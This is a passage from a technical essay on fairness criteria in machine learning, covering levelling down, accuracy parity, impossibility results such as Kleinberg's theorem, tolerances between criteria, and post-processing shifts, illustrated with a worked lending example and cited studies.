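The objection comes from moral philosophy, where it is raised against strict egalitarianism, the view that justice consists only in equality. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies it to predictors. One of the paper's examples, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a government that makes access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing. A strict egalitarian must call this an improvement, at least in one respect, although tenants lose their homes and nobody gains one. Many people find that absurd because they hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

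The paper's main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. It has lower recall for Black patients, so it flags a smaller share of those who will develop the disease. The hospital can help them by changing the system's least confident "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This causes more false alarms but finds more cancers. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap in recall remains, the hospital can close it by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The two recall rates then match, but more white patients have cancers that nobody looks for, and no Black patient is better off.

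Software that equalises recall can lower it for the better-served group without anyone intending this. A rule that recall must be equal doesn't fix the level, so an algorithm that also maximises accuracy picks the level that loses the least accuracy. Changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of these. Raising the worse-served group to the other group's level would mean overriding more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that lowering one group's recall while raising the other's is optimal when the scores are calibrated.

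To see how often this happens, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They used Fairlearn to predict high income from US census data, requiring men and women to have equal selection rates, equal true positive rates or equal true negative rates. In every case, the higher rate fell and the lower rate rose. The same happened with AI Fairness 360 on German credit data.

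When a gap closes because one group's selection rate falls while the other's rises, this doesn't by itself prove levelling down, because the fall may have been necessary for the rise. On the census data, requiring a minimum selection rate for every group raised women's rate to the level it had reached under equal rates, and left men's rate and accuracy unchanged. The cut in men's rate had therefore been unnecessary. Women's rate could also be raised to men's original rate, but with a greater loss of accuracy. Both results require that the number of yes decisions can grow, whereas an employer with ten vacancies can't select more women without selecting fewer men.

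The same idea, which they call a minimum rate constraint, also applies to errors, where vacancies are not usually a problem. Requiring recall of at least 90% in every group is the same as capping the average 0/1 loss at 10% among the people in each group with y = 1. This is bounded group loss applied only to those people, and making predictions worse for a well-served group never helps to satisfy it.

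Levelling down is easy to miss because fairness reports often give only the gap. In the lender's table, two predictors have a gap of zero, but one has a loss of 0.20 in each group and the other has a loss of 0.19. A report of the gap alone would not distinguish them. A narrower gap can also mean that every group is worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, in which most fairness methods brought the groups' recall closer together by lowering it, on average, for every group. Anyone who applies accuracy parity should therefore publish each group's loss before and after doing so.

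### What can be said for equality

Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare. They can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. This answers the objection to egalitarianism, but it gives the lender no reason to make A's predictions less accurate. A defence of accuracy parity must show that equal accuracy has some further benefit.

A ceiling on each group's loss may miss something that matters about the relation between the groups, because it allows any gap beneath it. Suppose the lender buys better data about A's applicants only, and A's loss falls from 0.16 to 0.05 while B's stays at 0.20. The lender still meets a ceiling of 0.20, but the gap has grown from 0.04 to 0.15, and B's applicants may reasonably ask why the company invested in one group and not the other. If unequal service is itself wrong, because it treats some people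 as mattering less, a lender can commit that wrong while meeting the ceiling. Kuppler and colleagues see no obvious reason why some individuals should face a higher probability of error than others, though Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise them on this point.

This is a good argument for monitoring the gap and improving B's predictions, but a weak one for making A's worse. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closures in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The closures treated Black and white residents equally by leaving both without public pools, but they made the contempt behind the earlier segregation plainer.

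Competition provides a stronger defence of levelling down. A cancer test for one patient doesn't become less useful when another patient's test improves, but applicants for loans from a limited budget compete with each other. Suppose the lender funds a fixed number of applicants, starting with the highest scores. A's best borrowers get high scores because the predictions for A are accurate, while the scores of good borrowers in B stay closer to the group average. If the lender replaced most of A's scores with 0.70, applicants from B who scored above 0.70 would move ahead of many people in A. Some of them would get loans they would otherwise have missed, so it would no longer be true that the change helps nobody. However, the lender would also fund more defaults, and improving B's scores would be a better remedy if it were possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some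 such cases, where an entrenched advantage blocks fair access to something scarce.

They also accept it as a form of pressure. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while a dispute over same-sex marriage went through the courts, and supporters of same-sex couples saw this as helping their cause. A developer could similarly withhold a model that works well only for the majority, giving itself a commercial reason to fix it. But this works only if somebody chooses it, announces it and plans to end it. Nobody is under pressure when software lowers one group's accuracy by default and the report shows only that the gap is gone.

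### When no model can meet the ceiling

A ceiling has the opposite weakness to a tolerance on the gap, which the lender can always satisfy by making predictions worse (predicting 0.5 for everyone gives both groups a loss of 0.25). Some ceilings are impossible to satisfy. Let p be the true probability of repayment for people in a group who share the same recorded features. The group's loss is then

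L(a) = E[p(1 − p) | a] + E[(p − f)² | a].

The first term is noise, which is the same for every predictor that uses these features. Even someone who knew every p could not tell which of the people with p = 0.6 will repay. The second term measures how far the predictions are from the true probabilities. If B's noise is 0.19 and its second term is 0.01, no training method can bring B's loss down to 0.18.

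Agarwal and colleagues regard such a failure as useful information. They say that if some group's loss can't be brought below ζ, fairness requires more data for that group or more informative features. The formula shows that these remedies reduce different parts of the loss. Records of more applicants from B would improve the estimates of p, which can reduce B's loss by at most 0.01 here. To reach 0.18, the lender would need a new feature that separates people who now look alike, such as their history of paying rent. Exact accuracy parity would not reveal this problem, because the lender could satisfy it by making A's predictions worse.

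The reply holds only if a better feature exists and the lender may collect it. Some defaults follow from illness or job loss after the loan, which a lender cannot learn from an application form, and collecting other features would intrude on privacy. Chi and colleagues add that in fields such as education, collecting more data can be slow, expensive or impossible. If no better feature is available, the lender must choose between raising the ceiling and not using the model. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it is sometimes best to avoid a technological intervention altogether.

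### Where accuracy gaps come from

Most of the lender's gap existed before it built a model. Yes/no outcomes are harder to predict when the base rate is closer to one half, so predicting each group's base rate for all its members gives a loss of 0.21 in A and 0.2475 in B, a gap of 0.0375. The model reduces the loss by 0.05 in A and by 0.0475 in B, which widens the gap by only 0.0025. Someone who suspects that the lender put less effort into group B should therefore compare the reductions, which are 24% and 19% of the starting losses, as well as the model's losses.

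Chi and colleagues divide the causes in a similar way. Their bound on the gap, for outcomes and predictions between −M and M, can be written as

|L(a) − L(b)| ≤ 8M² · d + 3M · D.

Here d is the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event. With yes/no outcomes, it is the difference in base rates. D is the average difference between the groups' mean predictions among people with the same outcome, so it is zero when balance holds. The bound is too loose for judging the lender's model, but it is useful for guiding training. A different predictor can make D smaller, while d changes only if the outcomes do.

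Their method is designed to do this with a neural network that turns the features into an internal representation and predicts the outcome from it. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the person's group from the representation and the true outcome. Training keeps the squared error low while making the group as hard as possible to predict, and a weight λ balances the two aims. If the representation carries no information about the group beyond what the outcome reveals, people with the same outcome get the same distribution of predicted outcomes in both groups, and D is zero. One version, CENet, uses the adversary's predictions directly, and another, WassersteinNet, uses the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions. Both need the protected attribute only during training.

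Chi and colleagues compared their methods with bounded group loss and with a method that limits how well the protected attribute can predict the model's output. They used five datasets, on income, reoffending, crime, law school results and medical insurance costs, each with two groups, and averaged the results over ten runs. Their methods reduced the gap most, and on four of the datasets they gave the best combination of a small gap and a high R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. On the law school data, reducing the gap lowered R² a lot, perhaps because one group's features were much noisier. CENet was unstable as λ increased, failing to reduce the gap on the income, crime and insurance data and sometimes losing a lot of accuracy. Bounded group loss also narrowed the gaps somewhat, although it isn't designed to.

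The main comparison plots R² against the gap but doesn't show each group's error, so readers can't tell how much of the narrowing came from levelling down, meaning worse predictions for the better-served group. R² generally fell as λ rose, so total error went up while the gap shrank, and at least some of the narrowing was probably levelling down.

### Gaps measured in recent language models

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, report results for every group. Their task is to detect which ethnic groups a social media post is about, which can come before judging whether the post is abusive. They argue for accuracy parity because missing a group and wrongly naming one are equally undesirable. They trained a classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small language model, first in the ordinary way and then with a penalty on the squared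 difference in error between every pair of groups. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent on a corpus of 135,556 posts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers among posts about the group and the share among other posts.

| Group the post is about | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 86.91 | 83.86 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.87 | 83.42 |
| Latinx | 81.07 | 83.47 |
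| Asian | 80.31 | 83.18 |
| White | 75.01 | 82.58 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.91 | 78.32 |
| Native American | 64.99 | 78.95 |
| Largest gap | 21.9 | 5.5 |

Most of this is levelling up. Two groups lost up to 3 points, the two worst-served groups gained more than 10 points each, and the average rose from 77.29 to 81.97. The original gap can't have been mainly noise, since the small groups got much better results with the same posts and the same language model. On a second dataset, HateXplain, the penalty mostly moved accuracy from some groups to others. The largest gap fell from 10.96 to 5.19 points, but the average hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points for posts about Asian people and 2.5 for posts about African people, and rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points for the other three groups.

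Gupta and colleagues also argue that accuracy parity conflicts with equalized odds. For ordinary accuracy, it does when base rates differ between groups and the true positive rate differs from the true negative rate. A group with base rate π has accuracy π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (true negative rate). In their example, posts target one group half of the time and another group 10% of the time. With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.7 for both groups, the accuracies are 0.75 and 0.71. They conclude that both criteria can hold only if base rates are equal or the predictions are random. But predictions with true positive and true negative rates of 0.8 are far from random, and their accuracy is 0.8 whatever the base rate. Equalized odds also implies equal balanced accuracy, which the paper uses to measure the gaps, because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on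 the base rate.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*. They adapted LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, to detect hate speech, then added the parameter changes from training on posts about men. Average accuracy rose slightly, and average gaps in selection rates and error rates shrank. But accuracy remained lower for posts about women, the largest group in the data, and the averages did not show this. Even this model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and neither study measured the gaps in the leading models.

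### More than two groups

With seven groups, fixing the largest loss only caps the other six. Suppose two predictors have losses of (0.20, 0.19, 0.02) and (0.20, 0.12, 0.12) in three groups of equal size, and that 0.20 is the minimax value. Both satisfy minimax fairness. The first has the lower overall loss but serves two groups badly. Lexicographic fairness, proposed by Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, selects the second. It minimises the highest group loss, then the second highest among the predictors that achieve that minimum, and so on.

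The rule is sensitive to small errors. In an example from the paper, one model has losses of (0.5, 0.5, 0) on three groups, and another has (0.5 + 2α, 0, 0.5), where α is tiny. Only the first is minimax, so an exact calculation selects it. Overestimating the minimax value by α makes it acceptable to choose between the two models at random with equal odds, which gives expected losses of (0.5 + α, 0.25, 0.25). The second group's loss falls by half, while the third group's rises from 0 to 0.25. Because losses estimated from a sample contain some error, Diana and colleagues replace the exact rule with an approximate one that accounts for errors in the earlier steps. They prove that a predictor that satisfies the approximate rule on a large enough sample from each group also approximately satisfies it in the population.

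## Checking whether exact equality can be met

Some ceilings cannot be met, such as the lender's ceiling of 0.18, but exact equality of a single average almost always can. A predictor can usually meet it by ignoring the differences between applicants. The lender also needs a useful predictor, so it is not enough to know that some predictor meets the criterion exactly. When the lender wants to meet several criteria at once, there may be no exact solution.

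### One criterion at a time

If the lender gives everyone the same score c, the groups have the same mean prediction, the same distribution of predictions (demographic parity), and the same average score among people with the same outcome (both balance conditions).

A constant prediction c usually still gives the groups different losses. In a group with base rate π, its mean squared error is π(1 − c)² + (1 − π)c², which simplifies to c² + π(1 − 2c). For the lender, the gap between A and B is 0.15 × |1 − 2c|. The best constant overall is 0.64, with a loss of 0.214 in A and 0.256 in B. At c = 0.5 the base rate drops out of the formula, and every group has a loss of 0.25. Predicting 0.5 for everyone therefore meets accuracy parity exactly, along with the other criteria just listed, but doesn't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. The only criterion it fails is equal mean residuals, which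 are 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B.

With numerical outcomes, some constant equalises the losses of any two groups whose average outcomes differ, but that constant can be absurdly far from both averages. Suppose claims average 100 with a standard deviation of 20 in one group, and 110 with a standard deviation of 100 in the other. The constant that equalises the losses is then 585, more than five times either group's average.

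A simple test of whether a predictor is useful is to compare its loss with that of the best constant predictor. For the lender, the best constant has an overall loss of 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. Each criterion has a useful exact solution here. Shifting each group's predictions to a mean of 0.64 adds less than 0.01 to that group's loss. For accuracy parity, the lender can reach a loss of 0.19 in both groups.

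### Equal means and correct means

The lender may also want its predictions to be right on average in each group. Suppose that each group's mean residual is at most δ in size and that the mean predictions differ by at most ε. The gap in mean residuals is then at most 2δ. Since the gap in base rates is the gap in mean residuals plus the gap in mean predictions,

|E[y | a] − E[y | b]| ≤ ε + 2δ.

The lender's base rates differ by 0.15. If it allows a gap of 0.05 in mean predictions, then 2δ must be at least 0.10, so at least one group has a mean residual of at least 0.05 in absolute value. Mean predictions of 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B achieve this minimum. If the lender also wants to keep its overall average at 0.64, the means have to be 0.66 and 0.61, and the smaller group has the larger error.

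| Tolerance on mean predictions | Smallest possible worst residual | The same, with the overall average kept at 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Even a perfect predictor reproduces the gap in base rates, so a better model doesn't remove the conflict. With more than two groups, the pair with the most different base rates sets the limit.

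However, the inequality is reliable only if the recorded outcomes are accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that there are reliable data on who gets arrested, but not on who commits crimes. If B's true repayment rate were 0.65 but faulty records showed 0.55, mean predictions of 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B would be correct and within the tolerance of 0.05, but the data would show a residual of −0.10 in B. The predictor can also change base rates, for example when people change their behaviour because of how it classifies them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies this case and finds that it doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which take the base rates as given.

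### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result about scores. If the groups' base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can satisfy calibration within each group, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class at the same time.

The proof needs little more than two straight lines. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its members with y = 1, so the group's mean score equals its base rate π. Let u be the average score of people with y = 0 and v the average score of people with y = 1. Balance makes u and v the same in both groups. The mean score is also (1 − π)u + πv, which gives one equation for each group:

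(1 − π)u + πv = π, or u = (1 − v) × π/(1 − π).

For the lender, π/(1 − π) is 2.33 in group A and 1.22 in group B. If v were 0.8, u would have to be 0.47 for A and 0.24 for B, but balance requires u to be the same in both groups. The lines meet only at v = 1 and u = 0, where everyone who will repay scores 1 and everyone who will default scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would coincide, and any value of v would give the same u in both groups.

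This argument uses calibration only to make each group's mean residual zero. The theorem therefore also holds for a predictor that is right on average in each group but badly calibrated at particular scores. It applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

Equal base rates guarantee a solution, but it may be a useless one, in which everyone's score is the base rate. In the earlier insurance example, the mixed group has drivers at 5% and 15% risk, and everyone in the even group is at 10%. Calibration therefore requires a score of 10% for everyone in the even group. Drivers who claim must then average 10% in the mixed group too, and with calibrated scores this happens only if everyone in that group also gets 10%, so the only solution is a flat price. Kleinberg and colleagues show that with equal base rates a more informative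 solution exists exactly when one informative, calibrated set of scores gives the first group's positive class an average score at least as high as the second's, and another gives the second group's positive class an average at least as high as the first's. Mixing the two sets at random in the right proportion then gives balance.

They also say that equal mean scores are inconsistent with the two balance conditions when base rates differ, but this needs an exception for constant scores, which satisfy all three conditions. Under balance, the gap in mean scores is the gap in base rates multiplied by v − u, the difference between the average scores of the two outcome classes. For the lender's model, this difference is 0.24 in group A and 0.19 in group B, so a balanced model that separates the classes about as well would have mean predictions only 0.03 apart. If the difference were 0.8, the gap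 would be 0.12. Equal means and balance are therefore easier to satisfy approximately with a weak predictor, so a model that does so isn't necessarily a good one.

### When the conditions hold approximately

Kleinberg and colleagues extend the theorem to conditions that hold only within ε. Their tolerance is relative, so ε = 0.05 means that one group's average may be up to 5% above or below the other's. If all three conditions hold within ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with y = 1 score at least 1 − f(ε) on average in each group, where

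f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

This function goes to zero slowly as ε does. At a tolerance of 1% it is 0.105. The lender's base rates are further apart than that, so good borrowers would need an average score of at least 0.895 in both groups, compared with 0.771 and 0.636 now. At 5% f(ε) is 0.32, and at 10% it is 0.54. Once ε exceeds about 1.7%, f(ε) is larger than 0.15, so the lender's base rates count as approximately equal and the theorem implies nothing about the lender's model. Tolerances of 5% or 10% are common in practice, so the approximate theorem mostly implies nothing in the cases where people would want to use it.

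With absolute tolerances, the arithmetic of the exact proof gives a more useful bound. Suppose each mean residual is at most δ in size, and the average scores of people with the same outcome differ between groups by at most η. Then

(gap in base rates) × (1 − separation) ≤ η + 2δ,

where the separation may be that of either group. With both tolerances at zero, the separation has to be 1, which is perfect prediction. The lender's separation is about 0.2, so the left side is about 0.12. If the mean residuals are zero, the balance conditions can't both hold within 0.05. If δ and η are both 0.05, the right side is 0.15, and the bound no longer rules out a solution.

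The lender can make the two groups' average scores equal by subtracting 0.05 from every score in A and adding 0.05 to every score in B, as long as every score stays between 0 and 1.

| Average | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Mean residual | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mean score of those who repay | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.035 |
| Mean score of those who default | 0.483 | 0.494 | 0.011 |
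| Mean squared error | 0.1625 | 0.2025 | 0.04 |

Every gap except the one in mean residuals is now within 0.05, and each group's mean residual is within 0.05 of zero. But the lender's scores no longer mean the same thing in both groups. If the scores were calibrated before, a score of 0.75 now means an 80% chance of repayment in A and a 70% chance in B. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat equal scores differently, which calibration is meant to prevent.

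### Exact combinations for yes/no decisions

For yes/no decisions, it is possible to list the combinations that can hold exactly. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examine seven criteria:

- demographic parity;
- equal true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of people with y = 1 who get a yes;
- equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of people with y = 0 who get a yes;
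- equal precision, where precision is the share of yes decisions that are correct;
- equal false omission rates, where the false omission rate is the share of no decisions that are wrong;
- equal accuracy;
- equal ratios of false negatives to false positives.

A combination of criteria counts as possible here if the numbers of correct and wrong decisions can still vary when it is met, over a range of unequal base rates. All 21 pairs pass this test, but only five of the 35 sets of three do, and no set of four. Once the base rates are known, a true positive rate and a false positive rate describe each group completely, so two groups have four free numbers. Each criterion is an equation that reduces the free numbers by one, and most sets of three already force equal base rates or make some of the numbers zero.

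A combination of criteria that can be met exactly is not necessarily useful. For example, demographic parity and equalized odds (equal true positive and equal false positive rates) can hold together, but only if the decisions are unrelated to the outcomes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) argues that no finite checklist of criteria, however long, can certify fairness, because the groups can still differ in ways that the criteria do not measure.

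The lender's base rates show why equalized odds and equal precision conflict. Suppose the lender approves 80% of the good borrowers in each group, and 85% of its loans in each group are repaid. It then approves 33% of the defaulters in A but 17% of those in B. Group A has 2.33 good borrowers for each defaulter and B has 1.22, so approving the same share of good borrowers at the same precision means approving a larger share of A's defaulters. When precision and the true positive rate are equal across the groups, A's false positive rate is 2.33/1.22, or 1.9, times B's.

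Equalized odds and equal accuracy, on the other hand, can hold together in a useful way. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, show that if equalized odds holds exactly, then

gap in error rates = gap in base rates × |FPR − FNR|,

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the share of people with y = 1 who get a no. When the two rates are equal, the gap is zero whatever the base rates. In their COMPAS data, the base rates are 0.400 for white and 0.529 for black defendants. With a false positive rate of 0.30 and a false negative rate of 0.40 in both groups, the error rates would differ by only 0.013.

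When equalized odds holds only approximately, they prove that the gap in error rates is at most the gap in base rates times (FPR + FNR), plus twice the larger of the gaps in the true and false positive rates. This bound is loose. If the true and false positive rates each differed by at most 0.05 on COMPAS, with error rates close to the ones just given, the bound would allow a gap in error rates of 0.19, while a direct calculation gives a limit of about 0.06.

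Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to reduce both kinds of gap. On US census data, used to predict high incomes, the other methods they compared left a gap of about 0.12 between the error rates of men and women. Their method reduced the gap almost to zero but made more errors in total. It gives both outcome classes equal weight, which leads to many mistakes in the larger class because only about a quarter of the people in these data have high incomes. On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly the same size, their method lost the least accuracy of the fairness methods they compared.

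### Combinations within a tolerance

A small tolerance can also allow the lender's decisions to meet the requirements. In group B, the lender still approves 80% of good borrowers and 17% of defaulters, and 85% of loans are repaid. If it approves 75% of good borrowers in group A and 90% of that group's loans are repaid, it approves 19% of A's defaulters instead of 33%. All three of A's rates are then within 0.05 of B's.

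Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, study how common such solutions are. They used a computer to list the compatible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, in steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10 on each criterion. These counts depend on the step size, so only their relative size means much. Solutions were more common when the base rates were near one half. For example, base rates of 0.4 and 0.5 allowed more solutions than base rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

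With accuracy in place of precision, they derive a formula. If all three gaps may be as large as γ and the base rates differ by d, the share of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates that are compatible with the criteria is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²,

as long as γ is at most d/2. For the lender, with γ = 0.05 and d = 0.15, this is 89%. The formula comes from the same arithmetic as the result of Zhao and colleagues, since the tolerances allow FPR and FNR to differ by up to 2γ/d. But the 89% overstates the lender's options, because in half of these pairs the two error rates add up to more than 1, and tossing a coin would do better.

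Bell and colleagues then turned to real data, with five datasets and 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute. For each combination they asked whether some selection of people would satisfy the criteria on false positives, false negatives and precision within the tolerance. They fixed precision at no more than 70%, to imitate an imperfect model, and varied the share of people selected. Only three of the 32 had no solution at any share. Some of their results are:

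| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Shares selected that allow a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan, women and men | 20.9%, 24.2% | all |
| Mathematics test in Ukraine, urban and rural | 28.1%, 39.9% | 5–90% |
| Travel time in New York, white and Black | 48.5%, 69.2% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh, men and women | 44.8%, 90.1% | 5–10% |
| German test in Ukraine, urban and rural | 8.6%, 27.0% | none |
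| Ukrainian test in Ukraine, women and men | 4.3%, 10.7% | none |

(The New York data have four racial groups, and the table gives the lowest and highest base rates.)

The diabetes result looks surprising because the base rates are 45 points apart, but the solution is of limited use. If a clinic selects 10% of patients and at most 70% of those are truly at risk, it finds at most 7% of all patients. Since 61.5% of all patients are at risk, it misses at least 88% of the at-risk patients. That may be acceptable if the clinic can treat only a few people anyway. Bell and colleagues attribute the advantage of short lists to their higher precision. Another, simpler reason is that when almost nobody is selected, the true and false positive rates are low in every group and can't differ by much.

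A more serious limitation is that the selections were made with knowledge of the outcomes. Bell and colleagues argue that if a suitable selection exists, so does a model that makes it, because a model could in principle contain a list of the right people. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that this assumes classifiers that can produce any set of decisions. The lender's case supports their objection. If its scores are calibrated, no rule based on them can separate the approval rates of good and bad borrowers by more than 0.53 in group A and 0.44 in group B. (The limit is the standard deviation of the scores divided by 2π(1 − π).) The compatible decisions described above need separations of 0.56 and 0.63, so the lender can't make them with its current model, even though they are consistent with the base rates.

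Jiang and Dobriban therefore first work out, for each group, which pairs of true and false positive rates a trained model can produce by applying a cut-off to its scores or choosing at random between cut-offs. They then search only among those pairs. On COMPAS and on US census data about income, the adjusted classifiers met demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at once, each within a tolerance. They changed few of the original decisions and lost little more accuracy than the best possible solution would. This is better evidence of compatibility than a count of possible selections, but it covers only two standard datasets, and the method uses the protected attribute to make decisions.

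Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose letting false negative rates differ between groups by up to a tolerance τ, for example 5%. They argue that a suitable τ guarantees a solution and can improve accuracy, but they don't test the proposal on data. Equal false negative rates alone can be achieved without a tolerance, because labelling everyone high risk makes the rate zero in every group. The tolerance matters when the solution must also be useful or meet many constraints at once. Wu and colleagues note that combining attributes such as race, religion and country of origin can produce more than a thousand subgroups, each with its own constraint.

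They also object to their own proposal because whoever sets the tolerance often knows which group will end up on the worse side of it. If a bank already refuses creditworthy Black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones, a 5% tolerance may let it keep a disadvantage of that size. If the bank used the tolerance to favor Black applicants instead, it could face a legal challenge over affirmative action. A symmetric tolerance can therefore predictably favor one group in practice, and reporting only the size of the gap would hide this.

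### Predictors that cannot use the group

If the law forbids the lender to use an applicant's group, it can't shift the scores of A and B by different amounts, and useful exact solutions are harder to find. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) describes two groups whose features are normally distributed, with different means and twice the variance in the second group. Any weighted sum of the features also has twice the variance in the second group, so the only linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity is a constant. Equal mean prediction is less demanding, because with two or more features the lender can choose weights that cancel the difference in means and still let the score vary between people.

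Demographic parity is possible without the group attribute if the predictor doesn't have to be linear, and Chzhen and Schreuder construct such a predictor, f, that also equalises a kind of loss. They start from f*, the most accurate predictor that doesn't use the group, and compare how common each combination of features is in the two groups. Where a combination is equally common, f keeps the value of f*. Every other combination is more common in one group, and only this surplus can make the distributions of predictions differ. The method ranks each group's surplus by f* and gives the same prediction to the same rank in both groups, so the two surpluses have identical distributions of predictions and f satisfies demographic parity. The prediction for each rank can still be chosen freely, and one choice equalises the loss, measured as the average of (f* − f)² in each group.

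This second property is weaker than accuracy parity because it compares the new predictions with f*, not with what people actually did. If knowing someone's group adds nothing to what the features reveal about repayment, each group's true loss is the loss of f* plus this average. So if f* were the lender's current model, the gap of 0.04 would remain.

Chzhen and Schreuder themselves consider the predictor unsuitable for real use. Since its input doesn't include a person's group, it in effect estimates the group from the features, and it treats someone from A whose features are more typical of B as if they came from B. Two members of A with the same value of f* can get different predictions only because one of them resembles the other group. A predictor that is allowed to use the group attribute can avoid this.

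## Adjusting a finished model, and what each tolerance costs

A lender whose mean predictions for two groups differ by 0.15 can bring them closer without retraining its model, by lowering every score in one group by a constant and raising every score in the other by a constant. This is the simplest kind of post-processing, which means changing the predictions of a finished model. The lender can also calculate exactly how much accuracy it loses at each tolerance.

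### Shifting each group by a constant

Let D be the present gap in mean prediction, and let r_A and r_B be the groups' shares of all applicants, here 0.6 and 0.4. The lender adds s_A to every score in A and s_B to every score in B. To end with a gap of ε, it needs s_B − s_A = D − ε. Since the mean residuals are zero, a shift of s adds s² to a group's loss, and the overall loss rises by

r_A s_A² + r_B s_B².

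Substituting s_B = s_A + (D − ε) and setting the derivative to zero gives r_A s_A + r_B s_B = 0. This is also the condition for the average over all applicants to stay at 0.64, so the cheapest shifts keep the overall mean automatically. They are s_A = −r_B(D − ε) and s_B = r_A(D − ε), and the loss they add is

r_A r_B (D − ε)².

For the lender, r_A r_B is 0.24, so the lowest overall loss at each tolerance exceeds 0.176 by the following amounts.

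| Tolerance | Shift in A | Shift in B | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Added overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.1604 | 0.2009 | 0.0006 |
| 0.075 | −0.03 | +0.045 | 0.1609 | 0.2020 | 0.00135 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | +0.06 | 0.1616 | 0.2036 | 0.0024 |
| 0 | −0.06 | +0.09 | 0.1636 | 0.2081 | 0.0054 |

The added loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so halving the gap adds a quarter as much loss as closing it. Cutting the gap from 0.01 to zero adds 29 times as much loss as cutting it from 0.15 to 0.14. Even exact equality raises the loss only modestly here, by a tenth of the model's 0.054 advantage over the best constant prediction.

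The shifts can violate a second requirement, however. If the lender must also keep each group's loss below 0.205, the shifts for a tolerance of 0.05 are acceptable, but those for exact equality raise B's loss to 0.2081. The lender can still meet both requirements by lowering A's scores by 0.08 and raising B's by 0.07, which puts both means at 0.62 and B's loss at 0.2049. This adds 0.0058 to the overall loss instead of 0.0054, and the model then underestimates the total number of repayments by 200 for every 10,000 applicants.

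### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on each group's mean residual being zero. If a group's mean residual is ρ, a shift of s changes its loss by s² − 2sρ. For example, if the model overpredicted repayment in B by 0.05 on average, raising B's scores by 0.09 would add 0.0171 to B's loss, about twice the 0.0081 in the table. If the model underpredicted repayment in B, a small upward shift would improve both accuracy and fairness.

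Scores also have to stay between 0 and 1. Adding 0.09 pushes any score over 0.91 above 1, and capping those scores at 1 would bring back part of the gap.

Changing some applicants' scores more than others' can be better than shifting a whole group by a constant, but only if the model is imperfect. If h is the change to a person's score, the loss in a group changes by E[h²] − 2E[(y − f)h]. When f is already the true probability for everyone, the second term is zero. Since E[h²] is at least the square of the average change, a constant h then adds the least loss for a given average change. With an imperfect model, E[(y − f)h] can be positive, and changes that correct the model's mistakes may close some of the gap without increasing the loss. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group and be allowed to act on it.

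### Adjusting whole distributions

Two groups can have the same mean score but very different score distributions. Wang and colleagues extend the adjustment to whole distributions by ranking people within their groups. Let Q_A(u) be the score at rank u in group A, so that Q_A(0.5) is A's median, and define Q_B(u) in the same way. The difference between these quantile curves, Q_A(u) − Q_B(u), gives the gap at each rank.

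For squared loss and two groups, the added loss is the sum of two parts, one from changing the weighted average of the curves and one from changing the gap between them. Changing the average reduces accuracy without improving fairness, so the best adjustment keeps the average fixed at every rank. The loss from changing the gap is r_A r_B times the average squared change in the gap, where r_A r_B is 0.24, as before. If the gap is 0.15 at every rank, the method reduces to the constant shift.

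The best way to change the gap depends on how the tolerance measures distance:

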